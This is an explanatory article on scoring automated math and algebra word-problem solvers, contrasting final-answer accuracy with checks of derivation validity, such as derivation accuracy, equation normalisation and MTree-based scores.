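# Final-answer accuracy and valid reasoning: how automated problem solvers are scored

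## What a correct answer shows, and what it leaves open

An automated problem solver is a program that takes a question in mathematics or science and returns an answer. In a simple school word problem, a pencil costs 2 dollars and the solver must find the cost of 2 pencils. The right method is to multiply the price by the number of pencils, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. A solver that adds the two numbers instead also gets 4, but for 3 pencils it would answer 5 dollars instead of 6.

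Researchers mostly score these programs by final-answer accuracy, the share of problems whose final answer matches a reference answer. On the pencil problem, the solver that adds and the solver that multiplies both get full marks. In work on word problems, final-answer accuracy is commonly called value accuracy, and sometimes solution accuracy. Bin, Han and colleagues (2023) use the term value accuracy in *Non-Autoregressive Math Word Problem Solver with Unified Tree Structure* and point out that it doesn't account for whether the solving procedure is valid.

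A derivation is whatever leads from the problem to the answer. In a written solution, it is the steps. In a word problem, it is the expression and the source of each number in it. The source matters because the same expression can come from valid or invalid reasoning. In the problem above, adding 2 dollars for one pencil to 2 dollars for the other is valid and gives 2 + 2. The bad solver also gets 2 + 2, but it adds a number of pencils to a number of dollars.

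A derivation is valid if each step follows from what the problem states or what the solver has already established, and the steps support the answer. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two 6s reaches the right answer by an invalid step. Striking out the 6s in 26/64 gives 2/4, but 26/64 equals 13/32.

Expressions are easier to compare when drawn as expression trees, which have operators at the branching points and numbers or variables at the ends. In the tree for 2 × (3 + 1), the × is at the top, with 2 on one side and on the other a + that branches into 3 and 1. A program calculates the value from the ends upward, which gives 8 here. A scorer can compare that number with the reference answer, or it can compare the expressions themselves. Expression accuracy is the share of problems whose predicted expression matches the reference expression symbol for symbol.

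Both comparisons produce errors. A false positive is a solution that is marked correct although its derivation is invalid, such as one that adds dollars to pencils. A false negative is a correct solution that is marked wrong. For example, if the reference expression is 2 × 3, a symbol-by-symbol comparison rejects 3 × 2. Researchers call 3 × 2 a solution variant, meaning another correct way of writing or ordering the same solution.

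### Many derivations, one value

A valid derivation leads to the right answer, so a wrong answer shows that there is an error in either the derivation or the answer key. But a correct answer doesn't show that the derivation was valid, because a great many different expression trees evaluate to the same number.

The British television quiz *Countdown* gives an idea of how many different solutions can reach the same answer. Contestants get six numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers arithmetically to make the target, using each at most once. Hutton's *The countdown problem* describes a program that lists every solution, allowing only positive whole numbers as intermediate results. For the numbers 1, 3, 7, 10, 25 and 50 and the target 765, it finds 780. Many of these are variants of one another, and 49 remain when the program disregards the order of terms in sums and products, along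 with multiplication and division by 1. Some of the 49 still differ only in how they group a sum, but others have little in common. For example, (1 + 50) × (25 − 10) is 51 × 15, while (7 + 3 − 1) × (50 + 25 + 10) is 9 × 85.

In *Countdown*, any expression that equals the target number wins. In a word problem, the expression must also fit the story, and few expressions with the right value do. *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem* (Shao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) defines the set of possible solutions as Z = {z | f(z) = a}, which contains every solution z that yields the answer a when a program carries it out. Usually only one member of Z properly fits the question, and the paper calls the rest spurious. In one of its examples, which involves no faulty arithmetic, the question depends on the year a battle began. The text mentions 1876 twice, once for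 the battle and once for an event during it. A solver that uses the second mention gets the right number, but its solution is spurious.

In the pencil problem, let x be the price and y the number of pencils. The right expression is xy and the wrong one is x + y. They agree only where xy = x + y, which rearranges to (x − 1)(y − 1) = 1. Among positive whole numbers, the only such pair is 2 and 2, but there are infinitely many if fractions are allowed, such as 3 and 1.5, or 5 and 1.25. A value check compares the two expressions only at the numbers chosen for the problem. Trying both on random numbers would expose the difference, but a solution in prose often contains no formula to test this way.

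### Three separate questions

We can ask whether a solver's answer is right, whether its written derivation is valid, and whether that derivation produced the answer. The third question hardly arises for a solver that outputs an expression and then computes its answer from it. It does arise for large language models, the text-generating systems that now dominate the field, because they write a solution and an answer as one stretch of text, and the solution may have had little to do with the answer.

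Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, distinguish valid reasoning from faithful reasoning. They call written reasoning valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. They call it faithful when it reflects the information the model actually relied on. To test faithfulness, they suggest altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. A faithful account can still describe bad reasoning. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, warn of the opposite failure, in which written reasoning is fluent and consistent but "causally disconnected from the final answer".

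On the pencil problem the possibilities look like this.

| What the solver does | Answer right? | Written derivation valid? | Did it produce the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies price by number and writes that down | yes | yes | yes |
| Adds price to number and writes that down | yes | no | yes |
| Remembers the answer 4, then writes "price times number" | yes | yes | no |
| Remembers the answer 4, then writes "price plus number" | yes | no | no |

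All four score the same on final-answer accuracy. For *PRIME*, a benchmark for programs that check solutions, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label whether each solution's final answer is right and whether sound reasoning leads to it. A right answer with a flawed derivation counts as a "lucky guess". Such labels can be used to detect a solver that adds when it should multiply, but not one that remembers the answer and writes a clean derivation afterwards, because the written solution contains no errors.

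How much the reasoning behind a correct answer matters depends on what the solver is used for. Someone who wants the price of 2 pencils needs only the correct answer, 4, but predicting the solver's answer for 3 pencils requires knowing how it got 4.

### How much evidence a correct answer gives

A correct answer is still evidence of a valid derivation, and elementary probability gives the amount. Suppose that a share p of a solver's derivations are valid, and that these always give the right answer. Suppose also that an invalid derivation gives the right answer with chance g. Then a share p of all solutions are right and valid, a share (1 − p)g are right and invalid, and

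P(valid given correct) = p / (p + (1 − p)g).

Suppose a solver produces a valid derivation with probability p = 0.9, and an invalid derivation reaches the right answer with probability g = 0.05. On 1,000 problems, it produces on average 900 valid derivations and 100 invalid ones, and 5 of the invalid ones reach the right answer. Valid derivations therefore support 900 of its 905 correct answers, or 99.4%. If the problems are harder and their answers are easier to guess, with p = 0.2 and g = 0.15, the solver produces 200 valid derivations and 800 invalid ones, and 120 of the invalid ones reach the right answer. Valid derivations then support only 200 of its 320 correct answers, or 62.5%.

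Most of that drop comes from the difficulty. With p = 0.2 and g left at 0.05, the figure is 83.3%. With p = 0.9 and g raised to 0.15, it is still 98.4%, because guessing has little effect when few derivations are invalid.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly more general set-up, in which correct reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α and incorrect reasoning does so with a lower probability β. The formula above is the case α = 1 and β = g. Setting α to 1 seems harmless here, because a derivation that doesn't support its answer is not valid by the definition given earlier.

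The same result is perhaps clearer in odds. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that a check multiplies the odds of correctness by a fixed factor, the rate at which it accepts good candidates divided by the rate at which it accepts bad ones. An answer check accepts valid derivations at rate 1 and invalid ones at rate g, so the factor is 1/g. In the easy example, the odds of validity start at 9 to 1, and a correct answer multiplies them by 20, to 180 to 1. In the hard example, they start at 1 to 4 and rise by a factor of 6⅔, to 5 to 3. On a true-or-false question, where g is about one half, a correct answer only doubles the odds. Easy guessing weakens the evidence, while difficulty lowers the starting odds, so a correct answer deserves the least trust on problems that are both hard to solve and easy to guess.

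Most correct answers are false positives when p/(1 − p) is below g. For g = 0.15, this happens when p is below about 13%. A solver with no valid derivations would still score 15%.

The score doesn't show any of this. The solver in the hard example has a final-answer accuracy of 32%, and so would a solver with 32% valid derivations and no lucky hits. If g were known, one could recover the share of valid derivations as p = (score − g)/(1 − g). Examiners who correct multiple-choice tests for guessing use this formula, with g equal to one over the number of options. With open answers, nobody knows g without reading solutions, and the chance of a blind guess is a poor estimate of it. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a blind guess succeeds about one time in a thousand, but a solver that works out the first few cases and extends the pattern without proof may do far better.

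Averages over a whole test hide the problem further. Across the two sets of 1,000 problems above, 1,100 of the 1,225 correct answers have valid derivations, just under 90%, but the share in the hard half is only 62.5%.

Test designers can try to lower g. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, a collection of 100 research-level mathematics questions, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) told contributors that each answer had to be "unguessable", meaning that someone allowed several guesses should have no realistic chance of hitting it without working out the details. They sometimes found this hard because several questions turned out to have very few possible answers.

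### Why most tests score only the answer

Nwadike and colleagues observe that developers announce new language models largely in terms of answer accuracy, even on tests whose names suggest they measure reasoning. There are decent reasons for this, the most obvious being that checking answers takes little work. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 competition problems and put each final answer in a marked box. A program finds the box, applies some formatting rules and compares the answer with the correct one. The rules treat 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, for example, and accept the factors of a polynomial in any order. This prevents most of the cases in which a plain text comparison would mark a correct answer wrong. Nobody has to read the solution or translate it into the formal language of a theorem prover,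 software that checks proofs line by line.

Answer checking is also objective in that two honest graders with the same key will nearly always agree. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a set of 25 research-level problems, allows no partial credit or subjective judgment. Answer checking can also be used for problems that nobody has solved. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) contains problems that require explicit objects such as a number, a polynomial or a graph. For some of them, a program can confirm that an object has the required properties without a reference solution. The key can be wrong, though. Stump and colleagues corrected four of their reference answers during later rounds of testing, changing three of them to the answer a model had given.

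An answer check also does not depend on the method used. If one person solves a counting problem by induction and another by listing all the cases, both get credit for the correct answer. Because the check does not compare their work with a model derivation, it cannot penalise a valid method for being unfamiliar. This is an advantage if solvers may find methods that their examiners did not think of. The Leipzig contributors had to write out a solution to each question, but only to make them think through their own derivation. The solutions were not used in scoring.

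Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, think the convenience of scoring only final answers does not justify leaving the reasoning unchecked, at least in mathematics, where a right answer reached by faulty reasoning does not normally count. They have models write proofs in a very small formal language so that a program can check them. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) keeps ordinary mathematical prose and drops true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions because a solver can guess the answers. Producing its 245-problem proof-writing test required reviewers with doctoral-level training in mathematics to go through the candidate problems and proofs.

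## Algebra word problems: checking where each number came from

An algebra word problem asks for one or more unknown quantities, which people usually find by setting up equations. Automatic solvers of the mid-2010s also produced a system of equations, then passed it to a standard routine that computed the answer. Researchers could therefore inspect the derivation for misreadings that they couldn't detect from the answer alone.

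### Templates and alignments

Kushman, Artzi and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Algebra Word Problems*, split the task into two choices. Their solver chooses a template, which is a system of equations with empty slots for the numbers, such as Am + Bn = C. It also chooses an alignment, which links each slot to a number in the text and the unknowns to nouns. Together, the template and alignment determine the equations and therefore the answer. The average problem in their collection of 514, taken from the tutoring website Algebra.com, had about 4 million possible derivations.

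Alignment matters because the same number often occurs more than once in a problem. Upadhyay and Chang give an example about ages in *DRAW*, which describes their collection of 1,000 problems. Maria is four times as old as Kate, and four years ago she was six times as old. The equations are m = 4n and m − 4 = 6(n − 4), so Maria is 40 and Kate is 10. One of the 4s is a multiplier and the other is a number of years, but a solver that mixes them up still writes the same equations. If the comparison were with two years ago instead, the right answer would be 20 and 5, but the confused solver would write m = 2n and m − 4 = 6(n − 4), and get 10 and 5.

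### Three scores

Upadhyay and Chang (2016), in *Annotating Derivations*, compared three ways of scoring a solver.

Solution accuracy, the paper's term for final-answer accuracy, requires every number in the reference answer to appear among the solver's numbers, in any order.

Equation accuracy, adapted from Kushman and colleagues, compares the solver's derivation with a reference derivation. Because no dataset at the time recorded the right alignments, the scorer picks the reference derivation at random from those that lead to the reference equations.

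They proposed derivation accuracy, which replaces the guess with a derivation that human annotators have settled on. A solver scores 1 on a problem if its template and alignment are both equivalent to the reference, and 0 otherwise.

### Right answers from the wrong numbers

One of their problems has the equations 5m = 15n and 5m + 5n = 100, which give m = 15 and n = 5. The system m + 5 = n + 15, m + n = 15 + 5 has the same solution, but it describes a different problem, about two numbers that differ by 10 and add up to 20. Because this system doesn't use the 100, it would still give 15 and 5 if the total were 200, when the correct answer would be 30 and 10.

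Another problem states that 2 numbers have a sum of 25, and that 12 less than 4 times one of them is 16 more than twice the other. The right equations are m + n = 25 and 4m − 2n = 16 + 12. The solver wrote m + n = 25 and 2m − n = 2 + 12. These equations are algebraically valid, since the second is the right one divided by two, although Upadhyay and Chang class this as a correct solution from incorrect equations. But the solver took numbers from the wrong parts of the problem. The first 2 came from "2 numbers", the coefficient 1 from "one", and the other 2 from "twice". It never used the 4 or the 16. If the problem had 22 in place of 16, the answer should change from 13 and 12 to 14 and 11, but this derivation would still give 13 and 12.

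In the third example even the numerals are the same. The larger of two numbers is 2 more than 4 times the smaller, and they add up to 67. The solver wrote the correct equations, m − 4n = 2 and m + n = 67, but took the 2 from "two numbers" instead of "2 more". Comparing equations cannot detect this, even if the scorer first converts both systems to a canonical form (one agreed way of writing an expression), because the systems are already identical.

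### How the algorithm compares two derivations

A scorer that accepts only the reference template and letters would reject many solution variants. The algorithm in *Annotating Derivations* allows for these variants as follows.

1. Count the slots in the two templates. If the counts differ, the derivation is wrong.
2. List every way of pairing the slots of one template with the slots of the other, which amounts to trying every renaming of the coefficients. Three slots allow 6 pairings, and five allow 120.
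3. For each pairing, fill the slots with random numbers, using the same number in paired slots, and solve both systems. If the solutions differ, discard the pairing. Repeat until the pairing has failed once or passed 10 times.
4. If no pairing survives, the templates are not equivalent and the derivation is wrong.
5. For each surviving pairing, check whether paired slots take their numbers from the same place in the text. The derivation is correct if at least one pairing passes.

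The paper gives two templates that look different but are equivalent. The first is m = A + Bn, m = C − n, and the second is m + n = A, m − Cn = B. They are equivalent when A, B and C in the first are paired with B, C and A in the second. For example, if the random numbers for A, B and C in the first template are 1, 3 and 4, the first system becomes m = 1 + 3n, m = 4 − n, and the second becomes m + n = 4, m − 3n = 1. Both give m = 3.25 and n = 0.75. If each letter were paired with the same letter instead, the second system would become m + n = 1, m − 4n = 3, which gives m = 1.4 and n = −0.4, so the algorithm discards that pairing.

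Sometimes more than one pairing remains. In the sum 16 + 12, for instance, the two slots are interchangeable, and a solver that writes 12 + 16 should not lose credit. The algorithm therefore keeps all the remaining pairings for the last step.

The last step must also allow for repeated numbers. A problem about mixing a 32% and a 12% sodium solution mentions each percentage twice, and the solver can use either mention. The annotators mark such mentions as interchangeable. They would not do this for "two" and "2" in the problem with the sum of 67, because those have different roles.

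All three solutions above fail. The system m + 5 = n + 15, m + n = 15 + 5 fails immediately because its template has at most four slots and the reference has five. The other two solutions use the right template but fail on the alignment. A solver that gets the right equations, 5m = 15n and 5m + 5n = 100, also fails immediately if it uses a single 5 from the text in all three places, because its template then has only three slots.

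The slot count can also cause valid work to be rejected. In the pencil problem, the valid derivation that adds the two prices has the template A + A, with one slot for the price, while the reference A × B has two, so derivation accuracy would mark it wrong. The algorithm recognises different ways of writing a template and different sources for the same quantity, but not a different valid method that uses another set of numbers.

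### Why ten random tries are enough

A result called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma explains why random numbers are so much more informative than the one set of numbers in the problem, which is all that an answer check uses. In the form given in *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026), it concerns a polynomial f of degree d that is not zero everywhere. If we choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S, then

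P(f = 0) ≤ d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of values in S. The number of variables doesn't matter. To compare two polynomials, we apply the lemma to their difference. It follows, as *New Techniques for Constructing Rare-Case Hard Functions* (2024) points out, that two different polynomials of low degree cannot agree too often.

In the pencil problem, the difference between the right expression, xy, and the wrong one, x + y, has degree 2. If we draw x and y at random from the whole numbers 1 to 100, the lemma implies that the chance of agreement is at most 2/100. The chance is small because, for any fixed x, the difference (x − 1)y − x is zero for at most one value of y. The true chance is 1 in 10,000, because the expressions agree only when x and y are both 2. Even using the 2% bound, the chance that they agree in ten independent draws is at most about 1 in 10¹⁷.

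The lemma gives no such assurance about the numbers in the problem itself, because nobody drew them at random from a large set. School problems often use small numbers. If S contains only 1 and 2, the bound is 2/2, which rules out nothing, and the two pencil expressions agree in one of the four cases. The bound also applies only to two expressions fixed before the draw, whereas a solver with millions of derivations to choose from will usually have some wrong ones that give the right answer for the given numbers.

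The solutions of a linear system are generally fractions, but clearing the denominators reduces the comparison to one between polynomials. In the first of the two templates above, n = (C − A)/(B + 1). In the second, with each letter paired with the same letter in the first, n = (A − B)/(C + 1). These are equal only if (C − A)(C + 1) = (A − B)(B + 1). The difference between the two sides is a polynomial of degree 2, so with 1,000 possible values for each letter, the chance of an accidental match is at most 0.2% per round.

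Upadhyay and Chang don't use the lemma. Their proof sketch assumes only that two templates that are not equivalent agree with some probability ε below 1, so they pass R rounds with probability at most ε^R. The lemma adds a figure for ε. In *DRAW*, they drew the coefficients from between −1 and 1, where a computer can represent so many numbers that rounding is a bigger concern than chance agreement. Apart from rounding, the test can err only by accepting a false match, since equivalent templates always agree under the right pairing. Upadhyay and Chang found no false matches when they checked the results by hand, and using more than 10 rounds did not change the results.

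Random points are still used for this purpose. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recover a formula from data, compares formulas at 1,000 random points, with each variable between −100 and 100, and accepts formulas that differ only by a constant offset or scaling factor. *ERBench* also tested a computer algebra program, which can reject a correct formula because it fails to simplify it. It treated the recovery rate measured with the algebra program as a lower bound and the rate measured with random points as an upper bound. It found no difference between the two and kept the random points because they are several orders of magnitude faster.

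In all of this, the scorer puts new numbers into equations the solver has already written. A scorer can also run a different test by rewriting the problem with new numbers and asking the solver again, and this works even on solvers that produce no equations.

### What the annotation cost

Derivation accuracy requires a reference alignment for every problem. A program can often supply it, because each number in the equations occurs only once in the text. People have to supply it only when a number in the equations matches several in the text. That was the case for 21% of the problems in DRAW-1K (the collection of 1,000), 23% in ALG-514 (the one from Kushman and colleagues) and 35% in Dolphin-L, which has 832 "find two numbers" problems with hardly any story.

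Upadhyay and Chang timed their annotators on 50 ambiguous problems. Writing the whole derivation from scratch took 4 minutes per problem on average, and resolving only the ambiguous numbers took 1 minute. At 1 minute each, the roughly 620 ambiguous problems in the three datasets would take about ten hours, not counting the manual check of all the annotations afterwards. The annotators agreed 92% of the time, and most disagreements were about which numbers to mark as interchangeable.

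They also ran the template test on the datasets themselves, and merging equivalent templates cut the number of templates in each by at least 20%. When they added ALG-514 to DRAW-1K's training problems without merging templates, final-answer accuracy on DRAW-1K fell from 52.0% to 32.5%. With merged templates, it rose to 60.5%. They suspect that the two datasets used different styles for the same equations, so the solver was learning to distinguish equivalent templates.

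### One solver, trained in two ways

To test the three scores, Upadhyay and Chang trained one solver in two ways. In the first, they gave the solver only the equations for each training problem, and it learned from whatever derivation it found that led to those equations, whether or not that derivation was right. In the second, it learned from the annotated derivations. The second version had better information and should be better, so a good score should rank it higher.

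| Dataset | Trained on | Final-answer accuracy (%) | Equation accuracy (%) | Derivation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALG-514 | equations | 76.2 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| ALG-514 | derivations | 78.4 | 73.9 | 77.8 |
| DRAW-1K | equations | 52.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| DRAW-1K | derivations | 55.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| Dolphin-L | equations | 55.1 | 50.1 | 44.2 |
| Dolphin-L | derivations | 57.5 | 36.8 | 54.9 |

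On ALG-514, checking the derivation lowers both solvers' scores by less than one point. On Dolphin-L, the solver trained on equations drops from 55.1% to 44.2%, so about a fifth of its correct answers are false positives.

We can also use these figures to estimate g, the chance that an invalid derivation reaches the right answer. If we take derivation accuracy as the share p of valid derivations, then g = (score − p)/(1 − p). For the solvers trained on equations, g is about 3% on ALG-514, 8% on DRAW-1K and 20% on Dolphin-L. The Dolphin-L rate is far higher than blind guessing would produce.

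Upadhyay and Chang traced the large gap on Dolphin-L to alignment errors, which fits the dataset's higher share of ambiguous problems (35%, against 23% on ALG-514). These problems repeat a number, so a solver can pick the wrong occurrence of it. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. DRAW-1K has slightly fewer ambiguous problems than ALG-514, and its gap for the same kind of solver is 4 points. Part of that gap may be noise, since 4 points is only 8 of the 200 test problems. Stronger evidence comes from Dolphin-L, where the solver trained on derivations faced the same ambiguous problems and lost only 2.6 points. Repeated numbers let a solver be right by accident, and how often that happens depends on what the solver has learned.

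Equation accuracy gives the two solvers the same score on DRAW-1K and puts the better one more than 13 points behind on Dolphin-L. These errors come from choosing the reference at random. In one ALG-514 problem, Mrs. Martin buys 3 cups of coffee and 2 bagels, and Mr. Martin buys 2 cups of coffee and 5 bagels. The chosen reference took the number of his coffees from the number of her bagels, both of which are 2. Scoring against such a reference rewards a solver that makes the same mistake and gives no credit to one that reads the problem correctly. This probably helps the solver trained on equations, because it learned from derivations produced by a similar guess.

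On Dolphin-L, derivation accuracy improved by 10.7 points and final-answer accuracy by 2.4, which Upadhyay and Chang take as a sign that derivation accuracy is the more sensitive score. The argument is a little circular, since the second solver trained on exactly the kind of label that derivation accuracy checks. Final-answer accuracy also ranked the two solvers correctly on all three datasets. The false positives are stronger evidence for derivation accuracy, because one can read them and see that they are mistakes.

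### Later work on the same problems

A derivation in this sense records where the numbers came from but not what the unknowns stand for. Kim, Ki and colleagues (2022), in *EPT-X*, give the example of 12 coins, all quarters and nickels, worth $2.20. The answer is 8 quarters and 4 nickels. Earlier scoring ignored the order of the values, so it also accepted 4 quarters and 8 nickels, which are worth $1.40. Kim and colleagues count an answer as correct only if each value is matched to the right unknown. They also had people write a short explanation, such as "the total number of coins" for the 12, of every number and unknown in 3,581 problems, many from ALG-514 and DRAW-1K. In the process, they found wrong reference equations in 62 of the problems.

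Most later users of these datasets went back to checking answers. Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023), in *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, gave ChatGPT the 1,000 problems of DRAW-1K. It got all the values right on 51% when it could show its work and on about 13% when it had to give only the answer. They used the reference equations to study what makes a problem hard, for example by counting additions, but not to score the work. In one response they reproduce, ChatGPT sets up the right equations but makes an algebra mistake and answers 42 and 14 instead of 21 and 7. Derivation accuracy would not detect this mistake, because the 2016 solvers left the algebra to a reliable routine.

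By 2025 there was little room left for improvement on final answers. In *Program of Equations Thoughts to Solve Algebra Word Problems*, Lin (2025) had the language model GPT-3.5 write equations and then code to solve them, and it reached 98.0% on ALG-514 and 94.6% on DRAW-1K. When the model instead wrote the code in a single step, following a template, it reached 98.0% and 95.5%. Lin counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.01 of the reference. Applying derivation accuracy to such a model would take more than the old annotations, because when a language model writes a 2 in an equation, nothing links that 2 to the place in the text it came from, as the slots of the earlier solvers did.

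## Arithmetic word problems: one solution, many expressions

An arithmetic word problem asks for a single number, so a solver can write its whole solution as one expression. A scorer can try to check the derivation as well as the answer with little effort by comparing that expression with a reference, but it may reject correct solutions because most problems have many correct expressions and only one reference.

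Bin and colleagues give the example of Dana, who earns $13 per hour, works 10 hours on Saturday and 3 on Sunday, and spends $40 on Saturday. How much money does Dana have? We can add the pay for the two days and subtract the spending, 13 × 10 + 13 × 3 − 40. We can also multiply the wage by the total hours and then subtract the spending, 13 × (10 + 3) − 40. Or we can subtract the spending from Saturday's pay and then add Sunday's pay, (13 × 10 − 40) + 13 × 3. All three expressions equal 129, and they would still be equal with a different wage, hours and spending. But if the first is the reference, the other two count as wrong under expression accuracy.

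### Where the variants come from

Three laws of arithmetic produce nearly all of these variants. The commutative law lets us swap the terms of a sum or the factors of a product, the associative law lets us group them differently, and the distributive law lets us multiply out a bracket, as in 13 × (10 + 3) = 13 × 10 + 13 × 3. The number of variants grows quickly with the number of terms. A sum of three numbers can be written in 6 orders with 2 groupings each, which makes 12 expression trees. A sum of four numbers has 24 orders with 5 groupings each, which makes 120 trees.

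In *MWPToolkit*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran 17 solvers under the same conditions and reported both expression accuracy and final-answer accuracy. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 0.00001 of the reference, and gave equations that could not be solved a score of zero. On Math23K, a collection of 23,162 Chinese problems, expression accuracy was 9 to 12 points below final-answer accuracy for 15 of the 17 solvers. GTS, a solver that builds a binary expression tree from the top down, had an expression accuracy of 63.4% and a final-answer accuracy of 74.2%.

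So on roughly a tenth of the problems, these solvers got the right answer with an expression the scorer didn't recognise. The two scores can't show whether those expressions were valid variants or wrong ones that happened to give the right answer, as some did on the algebra problems.

### Normalising the equations before training

Researchers first addressed equivalent expressions because these variants interfere with training. A solver of this kind learns by raising the probability of the exact sequence of symbols in each reference expression. *Translating a Math Word Problem to an Expression Tree* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which Dan has 5 pens and 3 pencils, and Jessica has 4 more pens and 2 fewer pencils than Dan. Jessica's total is 5 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 10, but the reference could also be 5 − 2 + 3 + 4 or 4 + (5 − 2) + 3. If similar problems have references in different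 styles, the solver has to learn conflicting targets.

Their remedy, equation normalisation, rewrites every reference in one style before training.

1. Replace the numbers with symbols, in the order in which they appear in the text. Here n₁ = 5, n₂ = 3, n₃ = 4 and n₄ = 2, so the reference becomes n₁ + n₃ + n₂ − n₄.
2. If there is a shorter equivalent, use it. For example, n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₃ − n₃ becomes n₁ + n₂ + n₃.
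3. Keep the symbols as close as possible to their order in the text, which turns Jessica's expression into n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − n₄.
4. Draw the result as an expression tree and write it out with each operator after the two things it combines. This notation needs no brackets.

Normalisation raised final-answer accuracy on Math23K from 59.6% to 66.7% for a solver based on a recurrent neural network that reads the problem in both directions. Three other designs gained between 2.6 and 3.3 points. The first solver also improved with each part of the method alone, reaching 63.1% with shortening, 63.7% with reordering and 65.3% with bracket removal. The problems and their answers had not changed, so the first solver had been losing about 7 points to arbitrary differences in notation.

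Normalising equations also appears to narrow the gap between the two scores. In the comparison by Lan and colleagues, the gap is 9 to 12 points for every solver except the 2018 one and a successor that also normalises its equations, whose gaps are 2.8 and 3.1 points. Better reasoning does not easily explain these small gaps, because the two solvers' final-answer accuracy, 69.5% and 68.1%, is ordinary for the group. Most of the usual gap probably comes from differences in notation.

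According to *Reverse Operation based Data Augmentation for Solving Math Word Problems* (2020), the normalisation rules work only in limited cases, such as a chain of multiplications, so it adds the simplification routine of SymPy, a computer algebra package. *Graph-to-Tree Neural Networks for Learning Structured Input-Output Translation* (2020) objects that a normalised equation no longer shows the steps of the solution. In the problem about Jessica's pens and pencils, for example, the expression 4 + (5 − 2) + 3 subtracts 2 pencils from 5 pens, which makes no sense in the story, although the total is right and would be right for other numbers too. After normalisation, nobody can tell whether a solver wrote this or the sensible (5 + 4) + (3 − 2).

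### A tree without left and right

*Structure-Unified M-Tree Coding Solver for Math Word Problem* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2022) replaces binary trees with M-trees (written "MTrees" in later work), in which a node can have any number of branches and their order doesn't matter. A sum of four numbers is then one + with four branches, so its 120 binary trees all become the same M-tree.

Subtraction and division don't fit into such a tree because the order of their operands matters (5 − 2 is not 2 − 5). The MTree instead uses four operators whose operands we can swap freely.

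| Operator | Result | Applied to 2 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| + | the sum | 7 |
| × | the product | 10 |
| ×− | minus the product | −10 |
| +/ | 1 divided by the sum | 1/7 |

Each number at the ends of the tree can also take one of four forms: n, −n, 1/n or −1/n, so 5 − 2 can be written as 5 + (−2), and 5 ÷ 2 as 5 × ½.

A program converts an ordinary expression as follows.

1. Multiply out the brackets with SymPy, and write powers as repeated products.
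2. Replace subtraction and division. A single number takes one of the new forms. For a whole product or sum, use the new operators, so that a − b × c becomes a plus the ×− of b and c, and a ÷ (b + c) becomes a times the +/ of b and c.
3. Working down from the top, merge a node into its parent if they do the same operation. For example, (a + b) + c becomes one + with three branches. If one ×− hangs from another, the two minus signs cancel and leave a ×.
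4. Put a + at the root in every case, even if it has only one branch.

All three solutions to Dana's problem give the same tree. Its root is a + with three branches: a × that joins 13 and 10, a × that joins 13 and 3, and the number −40.

Wang, Ju and colleagues give each number a code made up of its form and the operators on the path from the root to that number. With binary trees, the training problems of Math23K need 1,290 different codes, which cover only 93.5% of the test problems. With MTrees, 153 codes cover all the test problems. Their solver, SUMC-Solver, predicts these codes and got 82.5% of the answers right, compared with 79.5% for a version of GTS that also used a pretrained language model to read the problem.

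### MTree accuracy and MTree IoU

Bin and colleagues used the MTree to define a score, MTree accuracy, which is the share of problems for which the predicted expression and the reference expression have the same MTree. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the total number of birds when there are 36 chickens and twice as many ducks. The reference expression is (1 + 2) × 36, and the solver's is 36 × 2 + 36. The solver's expression counts as wrong under expression accuracy but right under MTree accuracy.

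They also wanted partial credit for expressions that are right in places. MTree IoU, short for "intersection over union", compares the paths that run from the root to each number:

IoU = |P ∩ R| / |P ∪ R|,

where P contains the paths of the predicted tree and R those of the reference. The score for a test is the average over all its problems. Dana's reference has five paths.

- + → × → 13
- + → × → 10
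- + → × → 13
- + → × → 3
- + → −40

Suppose a solver adds the spending instead of subtracting it and answers 13 × (10 + 3) + 40. Once we multiply this out, the first four paths agree with the reference, but the fifth ends in 40 instead of −40. If we count a repeated path as often as it occurs, the trees share 4 paths and their union has 6, so the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67.

Another solver does not multiply the Sunday hours by the wage and answers 13 × 10 + 3 − 40. Its tree has four paths, because the 3 is now attached directly to the root. The three paths to 13, 10 and −40 are also in the reference. Together the trees have 5 + 4 − 3 = 6 paths, so the IoU is 3/6 = 0.50.

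### Wrong expressions with high scores

The expression 13 × 13 + 10 × 3 − 40 multiplies the wage by itself and Saturday's hours by Sunday's, and comes to 159. Its paths lead through a × to 13, 13, 10 and 3, and directly to −40, exactly as in the reference. Bin and colleagues treat the two paths to 13 in Dana's tree as duplicates, so a path apparently includes only the labels along it, not which × it passes through. If so, this expression has an IoU of 1.

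The collision can also occur when the reference has only one product. Since the root is always a +, 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 has the same four paths as 2 × 3 + 4 × 5, although the first equals 120 and the second 26.

Wang, Ju and colleagues had already met this difficulty, because their solver must rebuild the tree from the codes of its numbers. When a node has two branches with the same operator, they add an extra symbol to the codes to distinguish the branches. About 10% of the problems need the symbol, which suggests that collisions affect a minority of problems, though the example with 2, 3, 4 and 5 shows that a reference outside this 10% can also be affected.

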